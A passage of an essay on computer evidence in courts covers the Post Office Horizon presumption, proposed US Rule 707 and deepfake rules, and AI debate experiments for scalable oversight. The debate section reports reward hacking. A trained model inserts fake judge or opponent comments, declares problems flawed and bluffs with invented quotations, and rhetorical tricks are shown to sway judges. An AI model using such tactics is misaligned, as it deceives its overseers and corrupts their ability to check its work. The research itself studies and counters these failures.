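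Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo propose that jurors compare explanations instead of calculating probabilities. A civil jury would choose the more plausible story, and a criminal jury would convict only if there were a plausible story of guilt and none of innocence. This is probably closer to how jurors think, but it would not have removed Misra's difficulty, because theft is a complete story, while an unspecified software fault sounds like an excuse until someone can say what went wrong and when.

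### What a shortfall is worth

The formula is still useful for seeing what a presumption does. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 10,000 branches. In a given year, 1 in 200 has a theft, which always shows up as a shortfall, and 1 in 100 has a false shortfall caused by software. Then 50 branches have shortfalls from theft and 100 have them from software, ignoring the tiny overlap. If we know only that a branch has a shortfall, the probability of theft is 50/150, or about 33 percent, which is too low even for the civil standard.

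Now suppose the court presumes that Horizon was working. The 100 false shortfalls drop out of the calculation, and the probability of theft appears to be 50 out of 50, or 100 percent, even though the court has learned nothing new about the defendant.

Horizon would look reliable in this example, since 99 percent of branches had no false shortfall all year. A witness could truthfully say that it worked well for thousands of subpostmasters, as witnesses did say about the real system. But the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters whose branches showed shortfalls, and software errors were concentrated in those branches. A shortfall alone would reach the 91 percent threshold only if no more than five of the 10,000 branches, or 1 in 2,000, had a false one.

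Other evidence can change the odds of theft, which start at 1 to 2. If investigators find unexplained cash in the subpostmaster's bank account, and such a find is 20 times as likely if there was a theft as if there was not, the odds become 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 percent. Misra's false accounts were much weaker evidence of theft, because someone who could neither explain nor repay a false shortfall had much the same reason to sign false accounts as a thief did.

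The same calculation can account for missing records. Suppose that a prosecutor would produce the full logs 80 percent of the time if they pointed to theft, but only 40 percent of the time if they pointed to a software fault. The logs would then be missing in 20 percent of theft cases and 60 percent of software cases. Their absence would cut the odds of theft from 1:2 to 1:6, a probability of about 14 percent. An adverse inference therefore lowers the estimated probability of theft, whereas the presumption that the computer was working properly raises it.

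The real rates of theft and false shortfalls are unknown, so this method can't show how many of the 900 were innocent. But a court could see without the exact rates that the rate of false shortfalls mattered, and that only Fujitsu and the Post Office could determine it.

### The reform debate

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still suitable. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection programs. This would exclude evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It would also exclude breathalyser readings and reports of data extracted from phones.

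Mason objects that this line is hard to draw, because software also produces phone extraction reports, and extraction tools have bugs. He is right about phones, but there is a reasonable case for treating breathalysers separately. Police station machines check themselves against a sample of known alcohol content during each test, so a court has some evidence that the machine was accurate on that occasion. Courts had no similar check on Horizon's figure for an individual branch.

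The simplest reform would be to bring back section 69, as Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed in February 2026 in an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. But section 69 was easy to satisfy. An expert witness who commented on Wallis's article recalled a case in which a Marks & Spencer store detective vouched for a computer. Long after section 69 was repealed, Fujitsu's standard witness statements used almost the same words to assert that the system had been operating properly. And some subpostmasters say they were wrongly convicted in the 1990s, when section 69 was still in force, because of an earlier program called Capture. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British project on AI in criminal justice, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated. It proposes that prosecutors and software developers be required to show that a system is reliable.

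Ministers' main worry has been cost and delay. In 2024 a Conservative minister and then a Labour one told the House of Lords that nearly every case involves computer evidence, so a change could slow the courts. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, replied that being able to challenge such evidence matters all the more because it is so common. Both arguments have merit. Few defendants dispute that they sent a text message, and requiring an expert to certify every phone would use money the defence needs for real disputes.

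Mason's proposal deals with most of this. The parties would first identify the computer evidence they agree on. For the rest, the court would order technical disclosure and hear from experts. The extra cost would fall mainly on cases like Misra's, where the main evidence comes from a computer and the defendant says it is wrong. A defendant could still dispute a sound system to cause delay, so a judge would have to decide which challenges were serious without requiring the defendant to produce proof that only the prosecution has.

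Chakrabarti's second amendment, which the Lords debated on March 10, 2026, took a similar approach. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Arbuthnot read out parts of a letter from the minister, reproduced by Parallel Parliament. It said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Arbuthnot said these requirements had not brought those countries' courts to a halt. Kidron raised the problem of AI systems that produce plausible but false information, for which American rulemakers have drafted a separate rule.

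Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after talks with the minister, who preferred to use the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases are run and which the government can change without a new Act. The bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026, and the presumption stayed in force. Arbuthnot accepted the compromise but said it left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable".

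Requiring early disclosure of error logs would probably help a defendant like Misra more than abolishing the presumption alone. But the Post Office already had a duty to disclose and did not meet it, so new rules would need a consequence for non-disclosure, such as excluding the computer evidence when the logs are missing. Changes to criminal procedure would not help someone like Castleton, whom the Post Office sued in a civil court. Arbuthnot asked the minister to change the civil rules as well.

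In March 2026 the first of the Capture convictions was on its way to the Court of Appeal. The convicted woman had died, so her elderly husband was pursuing the appeal, which the Post Office opposed. In June an influential group told the Post Office that there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe (Flinders, 2026, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*).

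## Proposed Rule 707 and AI output as evidence

American rulemakers have drafted Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which would put the burden of showing that an AI system works on the party offering its output. Seema Misra, by contrast, had to find a fault in Horizon before the prosecution had to show that it worked. After three years of work on AI, the rulemakers are still unsure whether the courts need the new rule.

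The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted proposed Rule 707. It also wrote the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, the rule on expert witnesses. Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, chairs the committee, and Daniel Capra is its reporter.

### A gap in the rule on experts

Suppose the police have a blurred image from a shop's camera, and facial recognition software matches it to a man in their database. If the prosecution calls an expert who relied on the software, Rule 702 requires the judge to find that the method is more likely than not reliable before admitting the testimony. But the prosecution could instead call the technician who ran the search. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 does not clearly apply to a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The prosecution might even do without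 a witness by offering a written certificate that the system produced the result.

The judge would then ask only whether the output is authentic, and the standard for that is low. The output may therefore reach a jury more easily when the witness knows less about the software.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) describes a real case with a simpler device in its papers for the May 2026 meeting. A woman named Karen suspected someone was taking her mail. She posted an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her brother, and it arrived. She then posted it to her own address and tracked it to the home of a man named Gafford. He argued at his trial that she could not explain how an AirTag works, but in 2025 a federal appeals court held that her testimony was enough. Capra commented that the testimony was enough only because the standard was so low. One success in one trial is compatible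 with an error rate as high as 95 percent, by the method PCAST used for firearms examiners.

Judges have asked much more of experts who use such tools. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a federal court in Delaware excluded a damages expert who could not explain how a program scored the importance of patents. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York trust dispute, an expert had checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, but could not remember what he had typed. The court found his calculations untrustworthy. Capra thinks it obvious that if an expert must show that an AI tool is reliable, so must a party offering the tool's output without an expert.

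The committee wrote a new rule rather than add to Rule 702 because it had just amended that rule, and because a section on machines would have fit poorly in a rule that covers every kind of expert.

### Nobody to cross-examine

The usual remedy for a secondhand statement is to have the person who made it testify and face cross-examination. The committee concluded that the hearsay rule probably does not cover AI output, because the rule exists to secure cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. John Siffert, a member of the committee, and two colleagues wrote in an article that the right to confront witnesses does not apply either. On that view, a defendant can insist on questioning a chemist who tested a powder, but has nobody to question if a program did the test.

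A lawyer can type questions into a chatbot, but it takes no oath and faces no penalty for perjury. Its answer about an earlier output is also a new output, which may have little to do with how it produced the first. In *Weber*, the judge asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and Copilot answered that experts should always verify them. The judge learned more by entering the same calculation prompt several times and getting a different figure each time.

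No lawyer could run that test on a human witness. An opponent with access to the same version of a program can run it a thousand times, changing one detail at a time. This is a better way to find out how often the program is wrong than cross-examination, from which Santae Tribble's jury never learned how many people's hair would have matched. In its draft notes explaining the rule to judges, the committee therefore tells them to consider whether anyone can reproduce the output. It also tells them to consider whether the opponent and independent evaluators can get access to the system; Misra's expert had very little access to Horizon.

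Under the notes, an opponent could also offer contrary data, call an expert, or show that the system had contradicted itself. The notes still call the lack of cross-examination a concern and suggest that the judge warn jurors about it. A November 2025 version said that jurors should not assume evidence is reliable "or unreliable" because a machine produced it. The May 2026 version drops "or unreliable", so it warns jurors only against assuming that such evidence is reliable, whereas English law presumes that computers work.

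### The published rule and the redraft

The advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Standing Committee, which supervises the advisory committees, agreed in June. But Furman said at the time, "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*.

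The draft rule came out in August 2025, and the committee held hearings on January 15 and 29, 2026. Overley (2026), in *Attacks Haven't Killed Judiciary's AI Rule, May Strengthen It*, wrote that the second hearing brought the most extensive opposition so far, though it was apparently constructive. The committee received more than 70 written comments. Of the 59 that arrived by the February deadline, only three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

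On May 7 the committee considered three new versions and preferred the second. These are the main differences between that version and the published one:

| | Published, August 2025 | Redraft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" evidence that would have to satisfy Rule 702 if a witness gave it | The same, but only if it is "a product of artificial intelligence" |
| Reliability | Refers the reader to the four conditions in Rule 702 | Writes out the four conditions |
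| Expert | No express requirement | Ordinarily required, with other proof allowed in "exceptional circumstances" |
| Notice to the other side | Mentioned only in the notes | Required, early enough for a fair chance to respond |
| Exception | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts a court can accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps |
| Definition | None | Taken from a 2020 federal statute on AI |

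The four conditions need some interpretation to apply to software. In the facial recognition example, the software's output must help the jury decide who was in the shop. It must be based on enough data, so the judge would ask whether the developers trained the software on enough faces like the suspect's. The method must be reliable, which a low error rate in independent tests could show. The police must also have applied the method reliably, and they may not have if the testers used sharp portraits but the shop's camera recorded a blurred image.

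One submission for the first hearing, published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), called for standards written for machines, objecting that readers should not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit algorithms. Capra replied that the same program would then face one test when an expert used it and another when no expert did. His argument is stronger, since a party could otherwise choose whichever test was easier.

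The change from "machine-generated" to "artificial intelligence" was meant to exclude emails, faxes and plain copies of a phone's contents. The definition covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That would probably exclude Karen's AirTag, which reports a location, and an accounting system like Horizon, which adds up transactions. The narrower wording makes the rule clearer but offers less protection, because ordinary software can make errors that are just as hard to see.

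### Whether the problem exists yet

The Department of Justice told the committee in May that it would prefer no Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said that the problem of litigants offering AI evidence without an expert had not yet arisen in court, and that judges could already require an expert. She also worried about common forensic tools that combine AI with older technology.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association answered in their comments that this is already happening, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee the same and gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool police use to extract data from phones. A straight copy of the messages may need no expert, but if police then use an AI tool to infer from them who is working with whom, that inference is work an expert would normally do.

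Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has helped develop the rule from the beginning, made the same distinction. She thought it untenable that under present law a judge could let a lay witness present Cellebrite's conclusion about who a "key contact" was, with no Rule 702 scrutiny. She also asked for a good-cause exception to the notice requirement, because a defendant may not know before trial that an expert will be needed.

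The court decisions in the committee's papers partly support each side. In *United States v. Gogic*, a drug-trafficking case, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted from the encrypted service SkyECC. The defence said that AI had probably helped to create the spreadsheets, and nobody from Europe would testify about how the police had decrypted the messages. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without further proof of accuracy, so the existing rules worked. But Capra was uneasy that the judge had reached this result by stretching the rule on authentication, which does not deal with reliability.

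In *Gatlin v. Welle*, Gatlin sued after St. Louis police arrested and jailed him largely because of a false facial recognition match. The database consisted mostly of people of colour who had received traffic tickets, and the officers had no training in the software. Rule 707 would have kept a match like this from a jury, but only after Gatlin had been jailed. Because most defendants plead guilty, most AI matches will affect defendants before any judge applies a rule of evidence to them.

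### Whether tests can replace an expert

*WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that favours strict gatekeeping, applauds the rule's aim but argues that its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Other critics explained how this could happen. The published rule sets conditions for AI output offered without an expert, which might suggest to lawyers that they don't need one. Some commenters wanted the rule to require an expert every time.

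Others thought that requiring an expert was too strict. They argued that if independent researchers have tested a program on thousands of known cases, the results may be better evidence of its reliability than a witness's testimony. Some expected that AI systems would eventually validate themselves, which would make the requirement outdated.

As a compromise, the redraft ordinarily requires a party to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The notes say that when nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and by producing studies that show a low error rate.

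There is a strong case for testing AI systems, because an expert who cannot see inside a model can say little about how it reached a particular answer. PCAST wanted courts to treat firearms examiners in much the same way. But courts need to read test results carefully. A developer would need 299 tests without an error before PCAST's method put the upper bound on the error rate at 1 percent. Even a much lower error rate can mislead a court. If facial recognition software wrongly matches one pair of faces in 10,000, a search through 500,000 photographs will produce about 50 false matches. An expert would ask how many photographs the police searched, which a judge with only the validation report might not think to do.

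Under the redraft, however, the expert may never testify before the jury. Roth noted that the text refers to "providing" an expert, which she took to allow a written statement to the judge. The third version before the committee would have required an expert to testify at trial and face cross-examination. The committee's preferred version better informs the judge but can leave jurors with only the AI output and a warning.

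### Deepfakes and draft Rule 901(c)

Rule 707 applies when a party admits that its evidence came from AI. The committee has a separate draft, Rule 901(c), for recordings and documents that one side presents as genuine and the other calls a deepfake (a fabrication made with generative AI).

At present, a witness who says that he recognises the people in a video can be enough to get it to the jury. The draft would change this in two steps:

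1. The party challenging the item must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated it with generative AI. Simply calling it a deepfake is not enough.
2. The party offering the item must then convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

A witness who recognises the people in the video would not ordinarily satisfy the second step, because a good fake would fool him too. If the judge admits the video, the challenger can still argue to the jury that it is fake. The first step spares people with genuine recordings from having to defend every one. The draft does not directly address the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest people gain when jurors come to think any recording might be fake. Its notes leave that problem to existing rules, which let judges exclude confusing evidence and stop lawyers from calling a recording fake without basis.

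Shapiro asked how anyone could get past the first step if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra replied that the challenger could point to other signs, such as which device the file came from. In September he proposed a list of eight signs, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the chain of custody. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that a person could see or hear at most two of the eight in the recording. Furman worried, conversely, that a defendant might shift the burden just by swearing that he was not the man in the video. Capra thought a judge would have to decide whether such a statement was enough. Depending on how judges apply the first step, the draft could therefore be too hard to use against a skilful forger and let defendants shift the burden to an honest prosecutor too easily.

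Few judges have had to decide such a dispute. The Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal trial judges in early 2026, and only 15 of the 931 who replied had seen a party challenge evidence as a deepfake. The survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged. One judge described an informant whose fabricated recordings had led to another person's indictment. The fabrication emerged in open court only at the informant's sentencing for obstruction of justice, and nobody has established that he used AI.

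Several committee members said that courts have always dealt with forgeries, and that offering fake evidence is already a crime. Riana Pfefferkorn, who wrote an influential 2020 article on deepfakes in court, still holds that judges have the tools they need, according to Starling Lab (2026). Furman thought AI fakes were different because they are easy to make, hard to detect and very persuasive to jurors.

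### The October meeting

In May the committee put off both drafts until it could hear from technical experts and trial lawyers, which it did in Boston on October 15, 2026. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the panel on deepfakes that she did not believe science would ever find a way to detect AI images. Devin Norder of Meta said people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic material. Both work on labelling AI content, so they have relevant experience but also some interest in courts relying on labels.

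Both rules remain drafts. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project amid disagreement over the burden on lawyers and the definition of AI. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version of Rule 707 would need more than three years to take effect.

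## AI debate experiments with judges who cannot check the evidence

Proposed Rule 707 would have a judge decide whether an AI system is reliable before a jury sees its output. AI debate treats neither system as reliable and relies on each to expose the other's false claims. To test this, researchers need questions with known answers and a judge who can't look the answers up. They have usually given the debaters a text and hidden it from the judge.

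### Stories the judge had not read

The first clear success came from human debaters. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science-fiction stories averaging 28,000 characters. The study used questions that most people got wrong after skimming the story for 45 seconds but everyone got right after reading it properly. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Two debaters who had read the story each defended an assigned answer before a judge who had not read it.

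The judge began by estimating the probability that each answer was correct, and these estimates were nearly always close to 50 percent. The debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns. In each turn, they could write up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story. The website highlighted genuine quotations in yellow, so the judge knew they were word for word. After each round, the judge could ask questions, revise the probabilities, and either continue or stop.

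The scoring rule rewarded judges for being honest about their uncertainty. If p is the final probability that the judge gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times she chose to continue, her score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

Before the charge for extra rounds, a judge who is 80 percent sure and says so scores −0.32 when she is right and −2.32 when she is wrong, for an average of −0.72. If she claims to be 99 percent sure, she scores almost zero when right but −6.64 when wrong, and her average falls to −1.34. The charge of 0.05 per round discouraged judges from prolonging a debate until they had seen the whole story. Each debater scored log₂ of the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer.

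For comparison, the team ran consultancy sessions, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. They assigned the answer at random, so the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, and gave the adviser twice as much space per turn.

Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about four times in 100. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team added consultancy four months after the debates began and the group of debaters changed in that time. Debates also took fewer rounds than consultancies and revealed less of the story on average (3.5 percent compared with 5.8 percent). Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants had to quote more because judges had no other reason to believe them. In a debate, a claim gains credibility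 when an opponent who has read the story doesn't dispute it.

The team also worked out why judges went wrong in about 25 debates and 25 consultancies. In 52 percent of the mistaken consultancies, a dishonest adviser had withheld the key evidence from the judge. In 46 percent of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, and in 38 percent the judge had missed a clear argument. A third of the mistaken debates ended too early, either after one round or just after the judge had changed her mind, so nobody could answer the point that had persuaded her. Judges were also overconfident. When they were at least 95 percent sure after a debate, they were right 88 percent of the time.

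The advantage disappeared when the debater was GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Judges were right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 was bad at both debating and consulting. It quoted less than half as much as the human debaters, and 35 percent of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87 percent) than for the right one (74 percent). The result is therefore weak evidence of how debate works between capable AI systems.

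Michael and colleagues compared their method with litigation and listed familiar complaints about trials, including that the better lawyer may win and that prosecutors have more money and better access to laboratories. Having the same model argue both sides would remove the difference in skill. It would not have solved Seema Misra's problem, which was that the Post Office and Fujitsu had Horizon's error logs and her expert did not. The student debaters did not have this problem because both sides had the entire story.

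### What a certified quotation proves

The highlighted quotations worked as authenticated exhibits. A party in court may need witnesses or a chain of custody to authenticate a document, but the website authenticated each quotation instantly by checking it against the story. Judges could therefore trust that a quoted passage was real, though a debater could still lie about what it meant. The pixels in OpenAI's cat-and-dog game gave judges the same kind of guarantee.

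A genuine quotation can still mislead. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain meant to abandon his crew, and one debater quotes him saying, "I won't wait for them." The next sentence may show that he was talking about spare parts. The judge can't see that sentence, but the other debater can quote it. Certification therefore protected judges from forged quotations, but they still needed the opposing debater to expose selective ones.

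This arrangement may account for much of debate's success in these experiments. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described work from 2024 in which AI debaters argued over the same kind of stories. Debate again beat consultancy, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning. But Google DeepMind found no benefit from debate when a weaker language model judged closed-book questions, which come with no text to quote. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate's advantage on story questions also shrinks when the judge can read the story, which they take to suggest that some of the gain comes from delivering evidence to the judge rather than from helping the judge assess it.

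Because the stories were fiction, the debate judges also didn't have to ask whether the text was accurate, a question courts can't avoid. A certified quotation from one of Annie Dookhan's drug certificates would be as authentic as a line from a story, even if the powder was not cocaine.

### COVID-19 claims and sources the judges could not open

One experiment did let debaters cite unreliable sources. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already dated by then, argued for three rounds over whether a claim was true. The researchers gave them a pool of web sources, in which accurate sources supported the true version of each claim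 and misinformation supported the false one. Judges saw what the debaters chose to cite but could not open the sources.

The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. Each judge gave a verdict before and after hearing the arguments. The comparison was again a single adviser who argued for a random side. These are the percentages of correct verdicts, from 448 sessions of each kind:

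| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For mainstream judges the gap was 15.2 points, largely because a lone adviser could talk them out of a correct answer. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer kept it only 39.5 percent of the time when the adviser argued against it, compared with 60.9 percent for sceptics. Sceptics may have been warier of an AI adviser in general, although they also improved after debate. Their gap was only 4.7 points and could easily be due to chance.

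After the consultancy sessions, the researchers picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The consultancy sessions had also given these judges practice. Their starting accuracy was only slightly higher than in those sessions, so they did not know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at learning from an argument. Some of the 10 points probably comes from this selection.

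Judges' stated confidence improved less than their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues graded the judges' stated probabilities with the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Debate judges scored 0.231 and consultancy judges 0.335. Always saying "50 percent" would score 0.25, so debate judges did only slightly better than that and consultancy judges did worse.

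Even so, this experiment is the most relevant to a disputed laboratory worksheet, because a debater could cite something false and the judge could not check it directly. The researchers measured the verdicts, not whether judges could tell a good source from a bad one. A judge might have reached the right verdict because a cited study sounded credible, because the opponent exposed a contradiction, or because she half-remembered the answer from the news.

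### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested a different arrangement in May 2026. One AI system, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its answer. A second, the critic, may agree or disagree. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends its own answer without a critic, so it never has to argue for something it considers false. This makes consultancy harder for debate to beat than a version in which the adviser must lie half the time.

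The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. The judge could see all the information, so a judge with enough skill could check any answer by reasoning alone.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge who approves all 100 is 70 percent accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41 percent, having caught none of the wrong answers. The researchers also read samples of the judges' reasoning to see how often a correct verdict came from the judge's own checking.

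| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
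| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, and they consider this the safer estimate. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong answers that they would otherwise have approved. A critic helped the programming judges much more than a second consultant did, so the benefit there did not come merely from having more to read.

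In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's speech as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and once there was a critic, the judges checked less and tended to summarise what each side had said, as if weighing testimony. There were only five pairings, and the same two lacked both features, so the study can't show whether one feature would have been enough.

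In the successful pairings, almost all the benefit came from the critic's first speech. Judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who saw the full debate on 94 to 99 percent of verdicts.

A judge can treat a criticism as a claim to check only if she has something to check it against. If the critic says that a program fails when the input is zero, the judge can trace what the program does with zero. In the imagined debate over the weight of bag seven, even a diligent judge has nothing to trace, so she has to treat both systems' statements as testimony. The judges in the two unsuccessful pairings treated everything as testimony.

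### Training a critic to win

The studies so far used debate to help a judge decide. The 2018 proposal was to use debate for training, which gives the debaters many thousands of chances to discover what persuades a particular judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tried this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026).

The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed during training. In the simpler method, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether it was correct, and the model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. Training made highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

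The model soon learned to exploit the judge, a problem known as reward hacking. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. It also added comments to its solutions that posed as the judge's or an opponent's. In one solution, an imaginary opponent called the logic sound, and the real judge approved the wrong answer. By 60 percent of the way through training, nearly all of its solutions contained these comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

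In debate training, a critic read each solution and argued against it before the judge voted. The same model played solver and critic, and each role's reward was its share of the eight votes, so a solver that won six received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stayed accurate for much longer than with the simpler method, and the solver's peak accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. The two-point gain is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

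This worked only when the researchers limited the length of the critic's speech. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce a critic who exploits the judge unless something restrains the players.

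Instructions to be honest did not restrain the critic either. In one version, its instructions were to treat the truth as its main duty and to confirm correct solutions. It often confirmed them early in training but rarely by the end, because doing so lost points. An English expert witness has much the same duty to the court, and hired experts face a similar temptation to neglect it.

When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning step by step and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to bluff. It routinely made up quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. The judge had both the problem and the solution, so these lies were easy to check. The website in the New York experiment would not have highlighted a made-up quotation. Giving the solver a chance to reply made this judge more accurate,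 although replies had made no difference with the stronger judge or in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

Learning to persuade the judge of the truth also proved hard. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever it was. This critic improved only slowly at convincing the judge, although another version had learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too erratic for the critic to learn from.

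One of the judge's instructions resembled a rule of admissibility. A solution could use standard facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree without proving them, but the judge had to mark it incorrect if it relied on an advanced theorem, paper or competition solution without a complete proof. The instructions warned that the solver might cite results that don't exist. The judge rejected a claim because of how the solver supported it, without deciding whether it was false, much as a court excludes hearsay. The exception for standard facts resembles a court's power to accept well-known facts without evidence.

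The rule was harsher than its legal counterparts. A court that excludes one piece of evidence still considers the rest, but here a single unproved citation made the whole solution fail, even if the theorem was real. There was also no separate gatekeeper, so the judge had already read the claim it was supposed to disregard. Both training methods used the same rule, so it can't explain why debate did better. The rule suits mathematics, where a solver can always be told to write out the proof, but a claim that a bag weighed 1.9 grams can't be proved that way.

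### Rhetoric in detective stories

Google's critic found its tricks through training, and they worked on a small AI judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University tested whether deliberate tricks also work on people. They had AI systems debate four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a cocktail party. The culprit wears pointed heels that dent the thick carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets.

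The debaters could interpret the facts of the story but not invent any. For each story, the researchers produced a plain debate and then rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four tricks:

- **Anchoring:** the speaker presents one early point as the standard and measures everything that follows against it.
- **Verbosity:** the speech is much longer than it needs to be.
- **Fallacies:** the speaker reasons badly but persuasively, for example by treating a single outburst at a colleague as proof of what someone is capable of.
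- **Jargon:** the speaker dresses up ordinary facts in technical language, such as calling a mistake about the time "a localized temporal inconsistency".

Each trick was used sometimes by the debater accusing the real culprit and sometimes by the other debater, so the researchers could separate its effect from the effect of being right. The 369 participants had not read the story. Each read one debate and chose a suspect, earning an extra 50 cents for choosing correctly.

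The tricks moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None of the four estimates was statistically significant by itself, so the study can't show which tricks work. The verbose speeches also contained an extra reason and extra facts from the story, so a reader who found them more convincing was not necessarily fooled.

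The researchers showed each rewritten debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model switched to the side using the trick and none switched away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from speeches selected for swaying AI judges, and jargon or padding picked at random would probably have a smaller effect. But training also selects persuasive speeches, and far more thoroughly, so the filtered debates may be a fair model of what a trained debater would produce.

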